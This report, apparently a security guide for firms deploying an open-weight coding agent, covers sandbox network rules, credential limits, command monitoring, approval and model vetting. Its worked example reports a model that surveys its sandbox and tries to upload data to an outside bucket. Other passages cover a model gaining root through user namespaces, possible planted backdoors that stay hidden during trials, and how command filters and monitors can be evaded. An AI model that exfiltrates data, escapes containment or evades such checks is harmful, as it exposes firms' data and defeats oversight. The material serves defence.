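A network block can fail without anyone noticing. Bartlett tried two settings in systemd, the service manager on most Linux machines, that are supposed to cut a program off from the network. When Bartlett applied them at the level of an ordinary user, the test agent could still reach the internet, and only one of the two settings left a line in the log.

Bartlett's first firewall rule blocked the agent, but it also rejected the last packets of every other user's connections. It stayed active on Bartlett's desktop for about six hours. All the tests passed during that time because they checked only whether the rule stopped the agent.

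Bartlett advises running one `curl` command from inside the agent before trusting the configuration. A firm should also try connecting to a hostname and to a numeric address, and try a name lookup on its own, since a rule can block one of these and miss another. If the network uses both IPv4 and IPv6, the firm should test both, and it should repeat the tests after every network change. Regular testing might have caught the misconfiguration that let Anthropic's models reach real companies.

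### Access keys and the metadata address

Blocking the metadata address, 169.254.169.254, keeps an agent from collecting the temporary keys of the cloud machine it runs on. A general block on outgoing traffic may not cover it, because the address is internal and many firewall rules cover only internet traffic. The proxy needs the same restriction, because if it runs on a cloud machine and forwards every request, an agent could request the metadata address through it and get the proxy machine's keys. Some providers use a different address, such as 100.100.100.200 on Alibaba Cloud.

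It is more reliable to give the agent's machine no cloud permissions, so that the agent has no keys to fetch. The agent then needs another way to reach any cloud service its task requires. For a bucket of test data, for example, the firm could issue a key that only allows reading from that bucket and expires when the task ends.

Least privilege means giving a program only the access its job requires. An engineer in a hurry may instead give the agent a personal access key, which might open forty code repositories and the customer database. A key with narrower access limits how much a bad command can expose, but the agent can still misuse the access it has.

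Short-lived keys mainly protect against theft. A key that expires after an hour is useless to someone who later finds it in an old log, but an agent can still do a lot of damage while its key is valid. The firm also has to run a system that issues the keys, and a long task may stop halfway when its key expires.

Cornelißen also recommends switching off unprivileged user namespaces, the Linux feature that the model in Cohere's offline test used to become root inside a private compartment. This removes one possible first step out of a container. However, web browsers and some sandboxing tools rely on the same feature, so switching it off for the whole machine could disable the software meant to contain the agent. A firm can instead block it only inside the agent's container.

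### Keeping the agent away from other systems

A small team might keep the inference server, the agent's shell and the engineers' own files on one workstation. The agent could then read the server's logs, which may contain other employees' questions, and change the record of its own commands.

InsiderLLM recommends putting the agent's tools on a network with no outbound access and keeping the model on a local connection that only the agent software uses. The agent software should run outside the sandbox and send commands into it, so it can write its logs where those commands can't alter them.

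Cornelißen advises firms to keep production systems, which serve customers, separate from test environments and never to expose real credentials to a model they are evaluating with network access. A firm knows least about a model during evaluation, so it should use invented contracts and fake passwords.

Separation requires extra machines and is less convenient, because people have to move finished work from one place to another. It also doesn't remove flaws from the code they move.

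### Checking the commands

Cohere's statement that "a reasoning trace is not a security boundary" is a useful general rule for designing controls. A security boundary has to hold whatever the program behind it does, as a firewall can. A reasoning trace doesn't qualify because nothing forces the model's commands to match it.

The traces are still worth keeping. Owen considers them useful for debugging, and after an incident they can show what the model was working on when it chose an address. But a firm shouldn't let a command run just because the reasoning before it looks harmless.

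Checking the text of each command before it runs is better, though it has limits too. A filter that rejects `curl -X PUT` would have stopped the Beijing upload, but it would miss the same upload made with `curl -T` or a short Python script. Nobody can list every way to send a file. A network rule works without such a list because they all have to open a connection.

According to Owen, the security company Zenity recommends judging each action against the task and stopping an agent that drifts. This could catch actions that network controls don't block, such as deleting files when the user asked only for a summary. Deciding what counts as drift is difficult. Owen thinks a request for a detection rule gives a model no reason to inventory the machine, but an analyst preparing to test the rule might well look in `/tmp`.

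False alarms are a bigger problem. The 200 engineers at the firm described earlier generate 250,000 agent turns a week, with at most two or three upload attempts among them. If a checker wrongly flags 1% of ordinary turns, it will raise 2,500 false alarms a week. Only about one alarm in a thousand will be an upload attempt, so reviewers will soon stop reading them carefully.

Blocked connections make a better alarm because each one shows that an agent actually tried to reach an unapproved host, and the security team can sort the attempts by destination. Many will be harmless requests for documentation, but an attempted upload to a storage service that nobody mentioned should be reviewed the same day. Owen likewise advises alerting on blocked outgoing connections.

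The log should record the complete command, the task, the result and the exact model version for each tool call. These logs will contain confidential text and sometimes passwords, so the firm has to restrict who can read them and delete them on a schedule. Logs help the firm find out what happened and how often, but they can't prevent it.

### Human approval

It makes more sense to require human approval only for rare actions that are hard to undo, such as sending a file to a new destination, than for every command. At 250 commands a day and ten seconds each, approving every command would take an engineer about 42 minutes a day, and most people would soon approve commands without reading them.

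The approval screen should show the actual destination and the contents of the file. If it shows only the model's description, such as "checking connectivity", the engineer is still relying on the model. Even with a good screen, an engineer may not know whether a long storage address belongs to the firm. Approval is therefore best combined with the allowlist, so that engineers can approve uploads only to hosts the security team has already accepted.

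### Vetting model files and serving software

The network rules around the sandbox don't protect the inference server from malicious code in the model's files. The basic precautions are to accept only the Safetensors format, leave `trust_remote_code` off and use versions of vLLM and Transformers with the known flaws fixed. The firm should download the model once, store it internally and have every team use that copy. The inference server then never needs to contact Hugging Face, so the firm can block all its outgoing traffic.

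Each file's hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file, is also worth recording. A match with Alibaba's hash proves that the firm has the file Alibaba published and that nobody has swapped it since, but it shows nothing about how the model behaves. A volunteer's compressed copy will have a different hash, so the firm can't check it against Alibaba's. The firm could avoid that problem by compressing the official weights itself, which would take some engineering time.

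The main cost is delay, because somebody has to review each new version before the engineers can use it.

### A worked example

For example, a firm might run Qwen3.8-Flash-Next as a coding agent that needs to install software packages and to read and change code on the firm's internal code host. If the firm also has a package mirror inside its network, the sandbox doesn't need a route to the internet.

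| From | To | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Agent software | Inference server | Allow |
| Agent software | Sandbox | Allow, to run commands |
| Sandbox | Package mirror | Allow downloads, refuse uploads |
| Sandbox | Internal code host | Allow, with a key for one repository |
| Sandbox | Metadata address, other internal machines, the internet | Block and log |
| Inference server | Anywhere | Block new outgoing connections |
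| Package mirror | Public package sites | Allow, for approved packages |

The agent's key for the code host lets it read one repository and write to a branch, which is a separate copy of the code. An engineer reviews the branch before merging it into the main version. The key expires at the end of the day.

Now imagine that an engineer asks this agent for a detection rule and the model repeats the steps from Cohere's test.

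| Step | What happens | What the firm can see |
|---|---|---|
| List `/tmp` | The command works. The sandbox is new, so the folder contains only files from this task. | The command, in the agent software's log |
| Check for transfer programs | The command works and finds `curl`. | The command |
| Read the DNS settings | The command works and returns the address of the internal DNS server. | The command |
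| Upload a test string to Beijing | The DNS server doesn't answer for outside names, so `curl` stops with error code 6. | The command, the error and the refused lookup |
| Check whether the upload worked | The check finds no reply from Beijing. | The command and its result |

The rules allow the first three steps because they do no harm in an almost empty sandbox, and blocking them would make the agent useless for ordinary work. The refused lookup triggers an alert. Someone on the security team reads the command, sees that neither the engineer nor any file had mentioned the bucket, and saves the trace.

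The same rules also block the other requests that researchers have recorded, which targeted the metadata address, the Alibaba file proxy and Jina's page-reading service.

Data can also leave the sandbox indirectly, through the code host. Many code hosts automatically build and test each new branch on a CI runner. The runner executes the agent's code, so if it has internet access, a script in the branch could upload files that the sandbox would have kept inside. The runner for the agent's branches needs the same network rules as the sandbox, and it shouldn't hold the keys that the firm uses to publish its software. The code host may also be able to send notifications to outside addresses, so the agent's key shouldn't permit changes to the notification settings.

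Under this setup, the agent can't search the web or read online documentation, which will inconvenience the firm every week. The firm could copy the most useful documentation to an internal server, which takes storage and upkeep but doesn't give the agent a new route to the internet. A web search tool would be more convenient, but each search would send text to an outside company. The agent could still damage its own branch or write a flaw that the reviewing engineer misses.

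### The lighter set for chat

A firm that uses the same model only for chat can leave out most of these controls. It doesn't need a sandbox, a package mirror or upload rules, because no software executes the model's text.

The firm should still vet the files, turn off usage reports and block the inference server's outgoing traffic. The chat page also needs a content security policy, which tells the browser which hosts it may load images and other material from. If the policy lists only the firm's own server, an image address in an answer can't carry contract text to an outside site. The page can also show the full address of each link, so employees have a chance to notice a strange one before clicking.

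The firm's main task after that is to notice when a chat-only model gains tools. Someone may add web search in March and a file tool in May, and neither change will look like the launch of an agent. A simple rule is to treat any new tool connection as a new deployment that needs its own review.

### Whether the cause matters

Cornelißen and InsiderLLM argue that a firm doesn't need to know why the model attempted the upload. InsiderLLM adds that network policy, unlike picking a different model, fixes the problem whatever the cause.

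A sandbox with no route to the outside network blocks an upload command whether the model memorised it by accident or somebody planted it. No explanation of the Beijing upload attempt would justify leaving that route open, so a firm can set up its sandbox today without waiting for an answer from Alibaba.

But the cause does affect whether the firm should keep using the model, and for what. An accidental habit appears whenever circumstances resemble the training data, so a large enough trial gives a fair idea of how common it is. A planted behaviour could depend on a condition that never occurs in the trial, such as a mention of a particular bank, and then the trial would not reveal it even if it ran for a year.

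A model with an accidental habit repeats old addresses and test strings, and most of its attempts fail visibly. But someone deliberately planting a behaviour could choose a method that the firm's rules allow. For example, a coding agent with no internet access can still write a subtle weakness into a payment page, which the firm will then put on the internet itself.

Switching from Qwen3.8-Flash-Next to the best alternative pays when the reduction in the yearly chance of serious harm despite the firm's controls, multiplied by the cost of that harm, exceeds the alternative's extra yearly cost. If the alternative costs an extra $200,000 a year and serious harm would cost $20 million, switching would have to reduce the yearly chance of harm by more than one percentage point. For an internal tool where the worst outcome would cost $500,000, the reduction would have to exceed 40 percentage points.

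Nobody can estimate *p* or *a* with any confidence, but the calculation still shows that the decision depends on how the firm uses the model and that the alternative also carries some risk. An accident is the most plausible explanation for the Beijing upload, and Zenity believes it was a harmless training artifact, according to Owen. The upload therefore raises *p* a little, though much less than a confirmed backdoor would. A firm that already accepted the risk of undisclosed training data has no strong new reason to drop the model, provided it has fixed its network.

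### Choosing models by country of origin

Some buyers would rather avoid the question by refusing models from certain countries. Educated Guesswork argues that the developer matters because using a model means trusting whoever provides it, and a local model, though somewhat safer than a hosted one, may still behave maliciously if an untrusted party trained it. Cohere, quoted by Owen, similarly says that self-hosting "just moves the black box inside your firewall".

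Unlike testing, a rule based on a model's origin works even against a behaviour no test would trigger. It also takes little work to apply to a known model. If the supplier is in a country whose courts the firm can use, the firm may have some remedy when things go wrong.

The evidence that origin predicts behaviour is mixed. Owen cites a study by the consulting firm Booz Allen in which three of four Chinese coding models wrote more vulnerable code for a government customer. Booz Allen noted that this did not prove intent. A government department could reasonably give the result some weight, since it would be that kind of customer. But the fourth model didn't follow the pattern, so a rule against all Chinese models would exclude some without the problem. It would also admit American models, whose agents have broken into outside companies' systems.

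Cohere wants governments to set requirements for where models come from. It would gain customers from such requirements, as Cornelißen warns readers to bear in mind, but that doesn't make the idea wrong. A rule based only on the location of the developer's headquarters would give buyers no information about the training data. Requiring a documented history of the model, including which earlier model it was built on and what data went into it, would give auditors something to examine, but it would be harder to enforce, and most American developers would have to disclose more than they do now.

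The US Department of Homeland Security has already ordered federal civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove them from their systems (Bot Mutiny, *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI*, 2026). Agencies can ask for exceptions, and the order doesn't apply to their national security systems. *Homeland Security bans DeepSeek use in federal civilian agencies* (Chen, 2026) reported the ban a week before Cohere published its findings. The signed order doesn't name Alibaba. Its original release date is 24 July, so the upload attempt played no part in it.

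Most firms would do better to apply the same network rules to every agent and consider a model's origin only for uses that those rules can't protect. A firm might let Qwen3.8-Flash-Next summarise contracts and write internal scripts, but choose a supplier it trusts more for the code in its payment system. According to Owen, Zenity similarly advises firms against giving up on open weights or trusting any single model blindly.

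Firms that sell to the US government may have less choice. The order also covers "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations", according to Bot Mutiny. An American company that built its product on DeepSeek's weights would probably have to replace the model to keep its civilian agency customers, even if it runs the model on its own servers with no internet connection.
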